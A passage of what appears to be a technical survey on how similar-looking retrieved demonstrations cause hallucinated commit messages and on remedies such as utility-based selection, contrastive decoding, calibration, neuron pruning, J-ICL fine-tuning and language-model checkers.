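In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how useful individual examples were, though for simulated robots. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built FakeContext-Bench.) A fixed model controlled a robot arm using an instruction, a camera image and frames from recorded demonstrations. Each task had 20 demonstrations, from which the researchers drew 60 random sets of five. They ran the robot ten times with each set and used regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success.

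They then compared several ways of choosing five demonstrations, using new starting positions. The table shows the results for 760 attempts per method across 19 tasks.

| Demonstrations chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured utility | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured utility | 43.8% |

In a task of putting a wine bottle on a rack, the most similar demonstration ranked 19th of 20 in utility, and in another task, with a bottle of ketchup, the most similar one ranked 18th. These ranks for single demonstrations are noisy. When Li and colleagues estimated utility separately from each half of the starting positions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.14. The average results are much more reliable, because the researchers tested the chosen sets on starting positions they had not used to estimate utility.

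Another of their tests resembles the lookalike problem. The researchers mixed demonstrations of two tasks that took place in the same scene but had different goals. About half of the five most similar demonstrations came from the wrong task, as expected by chance. When demonstrations were chosen by similarity, mixing them lowered the success rate from 70.0% to 52.5% on one task and from 47.5% to 35.0% on the other, although each figure comes from only 40 attempts. The researchers did not test whether choosing by utility would have solved this problem. A search over diffs faces a similar problem when two different changes affect the same function.

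Measuring utility took 600 attempts per task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor. Trying ten random sets of demonstrations ten times each and keeping the best took less computation and gave about two-thirds of the benefit. Removing only the five worst demonstrations and choosing at random from the rest did not clearly help. The advantage of choosing by utility over choosing by similarity disappeared when the sets contained ten of the 20 demonstrations.

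A robot repeats the same task, so earlier attempts show which demonstrations will help later ones, but each commit occurs only once. A team could measure how the timeout commit affected messages for other changes. However, that commit might be a good example for most network changes and still be a bad one for the retry limit. To avoid this error, the team would have to estimate the example's effect on the particular query.

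### Estimating utility for each query

Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, obtained such estimates from another model, Jev, which is a kind of language model that gives probabilities for decisions. They first retrieved the 20 examples most similar to the query, then asked Jev whether each would be a useful and relevant demonstration. They kept those with the highest probability of "yes".

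With eight demonstrations, this raised average accuracy on five classification tasks by 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points over similarity alone, depending on the models. The models that answered the queries were small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. On two of the five tasks, the examples that Jev added for Llama were individually less useful than the ones it removed.

The method needs 20 additional model runs per query, so Song and colleagues trained a small network to imitate Jev's scores. They report that the network stays competitive with much less computation.

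In the retry-limit example, Jev would receive the old message as well as the old diff, so it could detect that a message about timeouts does not suit a change to retries. But it might also rate the commit as a useful example of format, since the question does not separate the two. It also could not choose the download commit unless the initial search had placed it among the top 20. This limitation affects any method that only reorders similarity search results.

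Wen, Wang and colleagues (*You Only Edit Once*, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Jev-LDE, to improve a retrieved set of examples with one edit. It can keep the set, delete one example or replace one with another candidate. During training, it received a reward when a second, fixed model answered the query correctly with the edited set.

With one demonstration, the edit raised average accuracy on three classification tasks from 81.2% to 88.1%. In one timing test, it added 11% to the total running time. The small editor had to be trained to be useful. On a task of sorting questions by type, Llama 3 8B scored 52.8% with the retrieved example, 31.2% with the untrained editor's choice, and 65.6% with the trained editor's. Asking a small model to pick better examples without training it may therefore lower accuracy.

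On the same task with four demonstrations, Jev-LDE raised Llama's accuracy by 8.2 points, while the best possible edit would have raised it by 26.0. On algebra problems that Jev-LDE had not been trained on, its edits lowered the accuracy of two models by 0.8 and 1.9 points. Wen and colleagues did not test lookalikes separately. Jev-LDE could replace the timeout commit with the download commit, but a team would need a reward for accurate messages to train it to do this.

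### Coverage and contrasting examples

The methods so far mostly judge examples one at a time. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* introduces TopicK, which chooses examples that complement one another. Its main score for a demonstration d and query q is

r(q, d) = Σ_t a_t(q) · a_t(d) / k_t

The sum runs over topics t. Here a_t(q) measures how much the query q requires topic t, a_t(d) measures how well the example d covers it, and k_t is the model's zero-shot accuracy on it. Dividing by k_t gives more weight to topics on which the model is less accurate. After each choice, the software counts only the coverage that the next example would add, so a second example on the same topic scores low. The score also includes a term for ordinary similarity.

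On medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.3% without demonstrations, 67.9% with the eight nearest neighbours and 70.2% with TopicK. For a smaller Llama model, dropping TopicK's rule about new coverage lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points on three datasets. Before TopicK can select examples, GPT-4o must label the topics of every example and the target model must answer each one zero-shot. After that, selecting examples for a query requires only a small network.

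Suppose, using invented figures, that the query needs the topic "retry limit" at 0.9 and "network requests" at 0.6. The download commit covers the retry limit at 0.9, the timeout commit covers network requests at 0.6, and k is 0.75 for both topics. The download commit then scores 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.08, and the timeout commit scores 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.48. These scores depend on TopicK identifying the topic of the edit. However, it predicts topics from an embedding of the whole text, so the unchanged lines could lead it to assign the query and the timeout commit almost the same topics. The study did not test lookalike examples.

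In one case from the study, the question was what to call organisms that mainly eat plants, and the options included "herbivore" and "carnivore". TopicK chose one example about carnivores, one about herbivores and one about omnivores. The average probability per token of the correct answer rose with each example, from 0.35 with none to 0.46, 0.61 and then 0.73. The contrast between the three terms may have helped, but the second example also states that herbivores eat plants, which practically gives the answer.

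A contrasting example can help even when it does not contain the answer. Suppose the project's history includes another commit to `send_request`, which changed only the line that sets a buffer size. Its message is "NET-388: Increase buffer size to speed up uploads". Consider two rules that the model could infer from the demonstrations:

- The message names the setting in the edited lines.
- The message for a change to `send_request` is about timeouts.

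The timeout commit fits the rule about edited lines and the rule about timeouts equally well. If the buffer message has a probability of 0.2 under the first rule and 0.002 under the second, adding it changes even odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the first. The buffer example separates the rules because the function stays the same while the edit and the message change. An example from an unrelated part of the project would differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. So diversity alone is not enough, and a selector would need to look for old diffs with similar surroundings but different edits.

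The sentiment test by Qiu and colleagues provides some indirect evidence for this. Llama-2-7B did far better when half of the demonstrations had reversed sentiment than when all of them did. The mixture may have shown the model that the reversing words determined the label. But it also contained fewer misleading examples, which could explain the result equally well.

The buffer commit would do less to prevent the other errors. Its ticket number shows that the numbers vary, but not where to find the new one, so the model might still copy a number or invent one. Both old messages also give a reason, which could make the model more likely to add a reason that the query does not support.

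### Leaving demonstrations out

If no candidate is good enough, the software could leave the demonstrations out. The simplest rule is a minimum similarity score. It takes almost no extra work and should remove irrelevant examples, which were among the adverse demonstrations that Wu and colleagues found.

A minimum similarity score does not exclude lookalikes, though, because they score high, as in the misleading semantic transfer that Xiong and colleagues described. The timeout commit has a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 and the download commit has 0.25, so a minimum of 0.5 would keep the misleading timeout commit and exclude the better download commit. Any minimum high enough to exclude the timeout commit would exclude both.

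A better rule would include a demonstration only if its estimated utility is positive. Suppose a demonstration reduces the error rate by g when it suits the query and raises it by l when it misleads the model. If p is the probability that it misleads, its expected utility is

U = (1 − p) · g − p · l

The software should include an example only if p, the probability that the example is misleading, is less than g / (g + l), where g is how much a suitable example lowers the error rate and l is how much a misleading one raises it. If g is 4 percentage points and l is 20, the software should leave the example out when p exceeds 4/24, or about 17%. Even an example that is probably suitable can be too risky if the possible harm is large. Estimating p is difficult because it requires a judgement about the purpose of the change.

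Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, trained models to make a similar judgement. Their system, DiSP, draws random sets of demonstrations with one from each class. A judge predicts whether the target model will answer the query correctly with a given set, and DiSP uses the first set the judge accepts. If a random set works with probability ρ, the chance that at least one of K sets works is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K, which is 89% for ρ = 0.2 and K = 10.

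On five classification tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.4% with no examples, 73.3% with randomly chosen examples, 74.8% with examples chosen by BM25 and 77.6% with examples chosen by DiSP. DiSP's judges need training data from many runs of the target model, but DiSP was up to 23 times as fast as other learned methods.

If the judge rejects every set, DiSP adds a warning that it found no good demonstration, then uses a random set anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore did not test whether using no demonstrations would have been better. The experiments with the other learned selectors don't test this either. Jev always fills the available places. Jev-LDE can delete an example, but the researchers did not allow this when there was only one.

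Whether random examples work better than none depends on the model and task. In the DiSP experiments, random examples raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 66.9%. In the TopicK experiments, eight random examples lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the same test from 42.1% to 37.9%. A random commit used as an example would show the project's message format but also add an unrelated ticket number and subject to the prompt.

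Omitting the timeout commit would remove the source of NET-412 and make "timeout" less likely. It would also remove the project's format and vocabulary. A team could state the format in the instruction instead, for example by asking for a ticket number only if the developer supplies one. The model might still write "exponential backoff", because that term comes from its prior, which the choice of examples can't change.

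## Remedies in decoding, training and checking

A team that cannot find better examples can change how the model uses the ones it has by adjusting the model's probabilities as it writes, disabling some of its internal parts, or training it further. The team can also check the finished message. Researchers have tested most of these methods on summaries, short answers or school mathematics. None of them put a misleading lookalike into a commit-message prompt, so the methods' likely effects on the retry-limit example are inferences.

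### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each new token, once with the full prompt and once with part of it missing. The software then scores each token y as follows:

score(y) = (1 + a) · logit(y | full prompt) − a · logit(y | prompt with one part removed)

The constant a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. A token's score rises if the missing part made it more likely, and stays the same if that part made no difference.

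The result depends on which part of the prompt the software removes. Suppose the model has written "Increase" and, given the full prompt, assigns a logit of 2.0 to "timeout" and 1.5 to "retry limit", with each treated as one token. The table uses a = 1, and all the logits are invented.

| Part removed | Logits without it: timeout, retry limit | Score of "timeout" | Score of "retry limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
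| None (ordinary decoding) | – | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Query diff | 2.0, 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Demonstration | 0, 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Ordinary decoding picks the wrong term, "timeout". Removing the diff corrects this because only "retry limit" loses support, so the formula raises it. Removing the demonstration makes the error worse because "timeout" loses support and is raised instead.

A team that wants to weaken the demonstration's influence could compute the logits with and without it and set a to a negative value. With a = −0.5, the score is the average of the two logits, which is 1.0 for "timeout" and 1.5 for "retry limit". However, this would also weaken the influence of the project's message format, which comes from the same demonstration.

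In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) tested context-aware decoding, their name for the contrast that removes the evidence. (They are not the Shi and colleagues who studied model size.) In one of their examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the LLaMA model still answered "Two", partly because its training text was out of date. The document plays the same role as the query diff, so subtracting the scores the model gives without the document weakens the outdated answer.

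The table shows results for a LLaMA model and for FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions. The summary scores come from FactKB, a program that estimates whether a summary agrees with its article. The other scores are percentages of exact answers.

| Test | LLaMA 30B: ordinary → contrastive | FLAN-T5 11B: ordinary → contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM news summaries | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
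| XSUM news summaries | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| Questions about documents with an altered answer | 9.6 → 37.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 |
| Questions about the original documents | 23.8 → 34.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 |
| Proverbs with a required new ending | 25.8 → 50.6 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

The contrastive method helped LLaMA much more than FLAN-T5, which already used the documents well, so it may also do less for current models. It can remove some terms driven by the model's prior. In one summary of an actor's obituary, ordinary decoding gave his age as 82, which the article did not mention, and the contrastive version left the age out. Part of the gain on summaries may come from less random sampling, because Shi and colleagues sampled those tokens with some randomness and the formula tends to concentrate probability on the leading tokens. This does not apply to the other tests, where the model always took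 the top-scoring token.

In a commit message, this contrast should work best against misleading semantic transfer, when the diff supports a better term. It would do little to prevent NET-412, because the diff hardly affects whether the message begins with a ticket number. It would also do little to prevent "exponential backoff", because once the model has written "Increase retry limit and add", that term is about as likely with the diff as without it.

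The contrast could even strengthen a false reason. If an edit to a password check makes "prevent unauthorized access" more likely, the formula raises that phrase's probability further, even if the diff gives no reason for the change. Terms from unchanged lines, such as PostgreSQL in the Apache Doris commit, would also become more likely. Removing only the edited lines from the second prompt might work better, because the surrounding code would then influence both sides of the contrast equally.

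*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) puts the cost at twice that of ordinary decoding, because the model runs twice. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives a more exact count, which takes into account that the second prompt is shorter. If |c| is the length of the removed part, |x| the length of the rest of the prompt and |y| the length of the output, the ratio of the costs is

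(2|y| + 2|x| + |c|) / (|y| + |x| + |c|)

For a diff of 1,000 tokens, another 1,000 of instructions and demonstrations, and a message of 20 tokens, the method adds about 50% to the computation. It also requires the model's score for every candidate token, so it does not work with a service that returns only text.

### Contrasts with mismatched demonstrations

In *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) used the same formula with a different second prompt. They kept the demonstrations' labels but replaced each input with one from another class, so the two prompts differ mainly in how inputs and labels match. They compared this second prompt with one that had no demonstrations and one that had wrong labels. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on seven classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations and a = 1.

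| Second prompt | Random demonstrations | Chosen by BM25 | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| No demonstrations | 73.0% | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Wrong labels | 77.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mismatched inputs | 79.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Contrasting the prompt with a version that had no demonstrations lowered accuracy by about four points, even though the demonstrations were correct. A likely reason is that the contrast strengthens everything the demonstrations contribute, including a preference for the labels they contain. Contrasting it with a version that had mismatched inputs helped, but less with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones.

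For commit messages, the second prompt could pair the old message with an unrelated diff. If the model had copied "timeout" from the message, the logit of "timeout" would stay at 2.0, and so would its score. If the model had learned from the correct pair to name the edited setting, the logit of "retry limit" might fall from 1.5 to 0.8 with the mismatched pair. Its score would then be 2.2, higher than that of "timeout". But the model may not learn that rule from a single demonstration, and Peng and colleagues did not test text generation.

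*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the prompt unchanged but masks the model's retrieval heads in the second run. These attention heads extract relevant information from the prompt, so masking them should make the model hallucinate more. Contrasting the masked model's output with the normal model's strengthens the information those heads carry, but they might carry "timeout" from the demonstration as well as "retry" from the diff.

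### Calibration against common tokens

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured three biases in GPT-3. The model was more likely to give answers that were frequent in the demonstrations, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common in its training text. On a balanced set of encyclopedia topics, for example, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of the four demonstrated answers in 50.2% of cases, although a repeat was correct in only 24.7%.

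To estimate the bias, Zhao and colleagues kept the demonstrations and replaced the query with text that contains no information, such as "N/A". They divided each answer's probability for the real query by its probability for the empty one. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. If a real review scored 58% positive, the adjusted values would be 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label would change to negative.

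Replacing the query in calibration has much the same effect as removing the diff in contrastive decoding. Calibration scores a token only by the difference between its log probabilities under the two prompts, which in the earlier example is 0 for "timeout" and 1.5 for "retry limit".

Dividing the probabilities works less well in free text, where the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the query raises the probability of "retry" from 0.01 to 0.30, a factor of 30, and that of some obscure token from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, a factor of 100. Division then ranks the obscure token higher. Subtraction avoids this problem, and Zhao and colleagues found that it worked better for tasks in which the model writes its answer.

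They calibrated only the first token of such answers, because in their tasks it almost always determined the rest. They left open-ended text to future work. In a commit message, for example, the choice between "timeout" and "retry" usually comes after the first token.

Calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% with four demonstrations. On LAMA, it raised that model's score from 23.5% to 30.1% without demonstrations, but made almost no difference with four or eight. The smaller model, which had often copied answers from its demonstrations, improved only from 35.8% to 37.4% with four. These results are weak support for using calibration to reduce copying.

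Among prior-driven terms, calibration should mainly reduce stock phrases that are likely for any diff, such as "improve performance". It should have less effect on "exponential backoff", which the model associates specifically with retries.

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later method that estimates the bias using random words from the task's own texts instead of "N/A". For commits, the input could be a diff made of random code tokens. According to the survey, both methods can fail on inputs of several sentences if they estimate the bias inaccurately.

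### Attention intervention

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, studied demonstrations with worked solutions to mathematics problems. In one example, the demonstration stated that a jar can hold 160 quarters, and Llama 3 8B used this fact to solve a different problem. Removing the number would have damaged the demonstration, so the researchers looked for a way to block the number inside the model.

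They found that disruptive tokens had often taken in little information from the tokens around them before influencing the output. To find such tokens, their method averages each demonstration token's attention to itself over all the heads in a layer. It compares this average with λ / i, where i is the token's position in its demonstration and λ is usually 1. With λ at 1, the threshold for the 20th token is 0.05. If the average is higher than the threshold, the method stops the output from attending to that token in that layer. In Llama 3 8B, this affected about 16% of the demonstration tokens, many of them mathematical symbols.

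The researchers tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one to six demonstrations. They report average gains from the intervention of 1.735 points with retrieved demonstrations and 1.10 with random ones. Averaging the detailed results gives about 1.90 and 1.38, a difference of roughly half a point. Without the intervention, the models did worse with retrieved demonstrations than with random ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both results suggest that similar problems distracted the models more, though a half-point difference in gains could easily be noise.

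The benefit was much smaller in a larger model. On 254 algebra problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 40.9% to 46.9%, while Llama 3 70B improved by 0.4 points. On GSM8K, the larger model's score did not change.

Yan and colleagues also compared their selective method with blocking all direct attention from the output to the demonstrations. Full blocking prevented many of the distractions, but the model became substantially less accurate on problems it normally solved and wrote out its reasoning before answering less often. The selective method largely avoided both problems.

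The digits in NET-412 seem a plausible target for selective blocking because they have little connection with the surrounding words. The purpose of an old commit is probably harder to block because it depends on several tokens together. Direct copying was also uncommon, with information from the demonstration visible in only 17 of the 180 failures it probably caused. Yan and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the failures involved distraction, but they base this on their reading of attention patterns in a small subset.

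### Pruning copying neurons

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) permanently disable some neurons to reduce copying errors, which they define as wrong answers that match an answer in the demonstrations. In their example, the demonstrations count 2 vowels in New York and 1 in Lyon, and the query is Florida. Answering 1 or 2 would be a copying error because Florida has 3 vowels.

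They collected prompts that caused such errors. To estimate how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the copied and correct answers, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effects. They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero. They tried removing 1% to 10% of the neurons and kept the version that did best on further vowel-counting problems.

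Pruning the same neurons also helped with other tasks. With one demonstration, it raised the accuracy of OPT-350M, a small model, from 24% to 51% at capitalizing letters and from 20% to 29% at finding antonyms. Removing random neurons did not help. With four demonstrations, accuracy at capitalizing letters rose only from 92% to 97%, because the model already made few errors.

Most of the models in these experiments were far smaller than current ones, and the answers were very short. Pruning might reduce identifier copying in commit messages, but a correct message also needs to copy terms from the diff, such as "retry limit". Ali and colleagues found that accuracy rarely fell after pruning in tests that included tasks such as repeating the first item of a list, which is some evidence that copying from the query survived. Pruning has no obvious benefit when a hallucinated purpose is worded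 differently from the demonstrations or a hallucinated term appears in none of them.

### Training on rules that do not apply

Ordinary training in using demonstrations can make misleading ones more harmful. Li and colleagues, who built FakeContext-Bench, propose a method called J-ICL ("jurisdiction in-context learning"), which teaches a model when to ignore a demonstrated rule.

The method uses pairs of prompts with the same query and correct answer. In one pair, both prompts ask how often the letter "a" appears in a sentence, and the correct answer is 6. The demonstrations in the first prompt count letters normally, so the model has to follow them. Those in the second add 1 to every count, but its text describes this as a private proposal and asks for the ordinary count, so the model has to ignore them. Further pairs contain two versions of the rule that doesn't apply, so that the model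 doesn't rely on one wording or one kind of alteration.

The training loss for a prompt p with answer tokens y₁, …, y_M is

L = −Σ log p(y_m | p, y₁, …, y_m₋₁)

The sum covers only the answer, so the model is not directly trained to reproduce the false demonstrations, and no label marks them as inapplicable.

The table compares the original models with their J-ICL versions. ICLEval measures ordinary in-context learning, and the other two columns come from FakeContext-Bench.

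| Model | ICLEval | Realistic answers | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2% → 73.1% | 20.6% → 22.9% | 27.7% → 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.7% → 76.0% | 23.1% → 28.9% | 27.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% → 78.4% | 19.3% → 32.3% | 24.1% → 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% → 69.3% | 17.7% → 33.4% | 20.5% → 43.3% |

The average gains were 5.84 points on ICLEval and 9.20 points in realistic answers. Qwen3-4B also gave the false rule's answer more often, so its Reality Rate did not improve. When they gave one of the two answers, all four models still followed the false rule more than half the time.

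Methods that train only the use of demonstrations did worse. MetaICL, which trains a model on many tasks in few-shot form, lowered Llama's Reality Rate from 20.5% to 4.3%. Symbol Tuning, which replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, lowered Qwen3-14B's from 24.1% to 8.3%. When Li and colleagues removed all the inapplicable rules from J-ICL, Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate fell to 17.3%, well below the original model's. This is good evidence that the examples of inapplicable rules caused J-ICL's improvement.

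The training used about 50,000 records and 2,400 updates, and its results were sensitive to the settings. In Qwen3-4B, raising the share of training units with inapplicable rules from 40% to 60% improved the Reality Rate from 27.4% to 34.7% but lowered the ICLEval score from 73.1% to 62.9%, below its level before training. Doubling the learning rate had a similar effect.

A team could build comparable pairs of prompts from commits to train the model directly against misleading semantic transfer. For the same query, one prompt would contain a commit with the same purpose, and the other would contain a similar-looking commit with a different purpose. This task would be harder than the one in J-ICL, whose training prompts state where a rule applies. The timeout commit, for example, contains nothing to show that its purpose does not apply to the retry change.

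The correct answers used for training would also need to be checked for details that the input doesn't support. If a developer's message contains a ticket number or reason that is missing from the diff, training on that message rewards the model for guessing. The team would have to remove such details or supply their source in the prompt. With that done, training might reduce both copied identifiers and terms that come from the model's prior. Fine-tuning reduced the influence of the prior in the cipher and counting experiments, but in those experiments the input always contained the answer.

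### Tracing each term to the query

A check on the finished message can catch unsupported terms from any source. The simplest check searches the edited lines for each name, number and claim in the message. It doesn't need to establish where an unsupported term came from, as the full test of origin does. An exact search would reject all the unsupported terms in the retry-limit example but would misjudge the two phrases in the table.

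| Phrase | Found in the edited lines? | Does the diff support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "two more attempts" | No | Yes |
| "retry limit from 5 to 3" | All names and numbers | No, because the direction is wrong |

The search is most reliable for identifiers. Software can reject any ticket number that neither the query nor the developer supplied, which would always catch NET-412. For ordinary words, the search wrongly flags synonyms and misses errors that rearrange correct terms. Those cases require a reader or model that can interpret the edit.

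After finding an unsupported term, the software could delete it, ask the developer about it, or generate the message again without demonstrations. Deleting the ticket number or the reason would leave a correct message, but deleting "timeout" would leave one that still describes the wrong edit.

### Automatic detection metrics

In their study of code changes, Liu and colleagues tested 26 automatic measures on the messages their annotators had labelled. The measures included similarity between the message and the code, the model's confidence in each token, and the influence of the changed lines on the output. The researchers report AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated message above a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

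The best single measure for detecting hallucinated commit messages was a similarity score, with an AUC of only 0.617. Hallucinated messages tended to resemble the code slightly more than the others did. A combination of measures reached an AUC of 0.75, even without access to the developer's message. Its accuracy was about 79%, but accepting every message would be about as accurate, because only a fifth of the messages were hallucinated.

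Influence scores are the most relevant measures for tracing terms. For input token i and output token t, Liu and colleagues calculated

A(i, t) = xᵢ · ∂yₜ / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input token, and the derivative measures how sensitive the output token's score is to it. For each output token, they took the highest value among the changed lines, then averaged these values over the message. In the combined detector, greater influence from the changed lines made hallucination less likely.

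One code-review comment shows how influence scores can reveal an error. A developer added the argument `false` to a function call, but the model suggested passing `tlsClientConfig`, which the call already included. The new argument scored 0.009, while the highest-scoring part of the old code scored 0.137. The model still had high confidence in the names it repeated, so confidence would not have been a reliable sign that the comment was correct.

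These models received no demonstrations. If the prompt included a retrieved commit, separate scores for the edited lines, the unchanged lines and the demonstration might help distinguish copied terms from correct ones. A term driven by the model's prior might have low scores for all three, but this is untested.

*Lookback Lens* (2024) describes a detector that uses the model's attention patterns to identify hallucination as the model writes. At each step, the software samples several continuations, each a few tokens long, and uses the detector to choose among them. To help with commit messages, the detector would have to distinguish attention to the diff from attention to the demonstration, since a message copied from the wrong commit also relies heavily on the prompt.

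### Language models as checkers

A second language model can read the diff and judge whether the message fits. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models on this task. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied the prior in Llama 3.) They used 32,160 messages that matched their diffs and 19,967 that did not. They made the mismatched messages by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter real ones in seven ways. A manual check of 700 altered messages found only six that still matched the code.

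On average, the models caught 63.8% of the false messages and accepted 86.0% of the true ones. The paper's abstract reverses these two results, but only this reading agrees with its detailed figures. The next table shows the share of false messages caught for each kind of alteration. Kimi K2 caught the most overall.

| Alteration | Average of six models | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file name | 72.8% | 91.0% |
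| Wrong component | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Invented additional change | 66.1% | 94.3% |
| Wrong operation, such as "remove" for "add" | 65.7% | 82.3% |
| Important change left out | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Wrong function name | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Wrong purpose | 47.0% | 67.4% |

The wrong names resemble identifier copying, and the invented changes resemble "and add exponential backoff". The models caught most of these. They were worst at detecting a wrong purpose, which is the closest match to misleading semantic transfer and to invented reasons. The false messages were deliberate alterations, so the rates may differ for errors that demonstrations cause. Newer models would probably catch more.

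Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Kimi K2 stricter. It caught 82.2% of the wrong purposes and 92.5% of all false messages, but it accepted 77.6% of the true ones, down from 82.7%, and wrote about three times as much text. Adding one matching and one mismatched commit as demonstrations made five of the six models catch fewer false messages, with Kimi K2 falling from 85.1% to 77.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models followed the patterns in the examples too rigidly, so a checker may be safer without demonstrations.

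Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms when most messages are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated messages are false. A checker with Kimi K2's detection and false-alarm rates under the basic prompt would flag about 170 of them, along with 139 correct ones, so only 55% of its warnings would be justified. This may be acceptable if a warning only prompts the developer to look again, but not if the software automatically rewrites every flagged message.

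A checker can miss a false purpose in a message that describes a code change correctly. One altered message about Apache Doris correctly said that the change removed a line of debugging code, but claimed that its purpose was to improve monitoring. None of the prompting methods led to a correct judgement. The developer had removed the line because it could cause a bug, which the diff did not mention. A checker could still have flagged the stated purpose as unsupported, but it would have needed the bug report or the developer's explanation to identify the real purpose.
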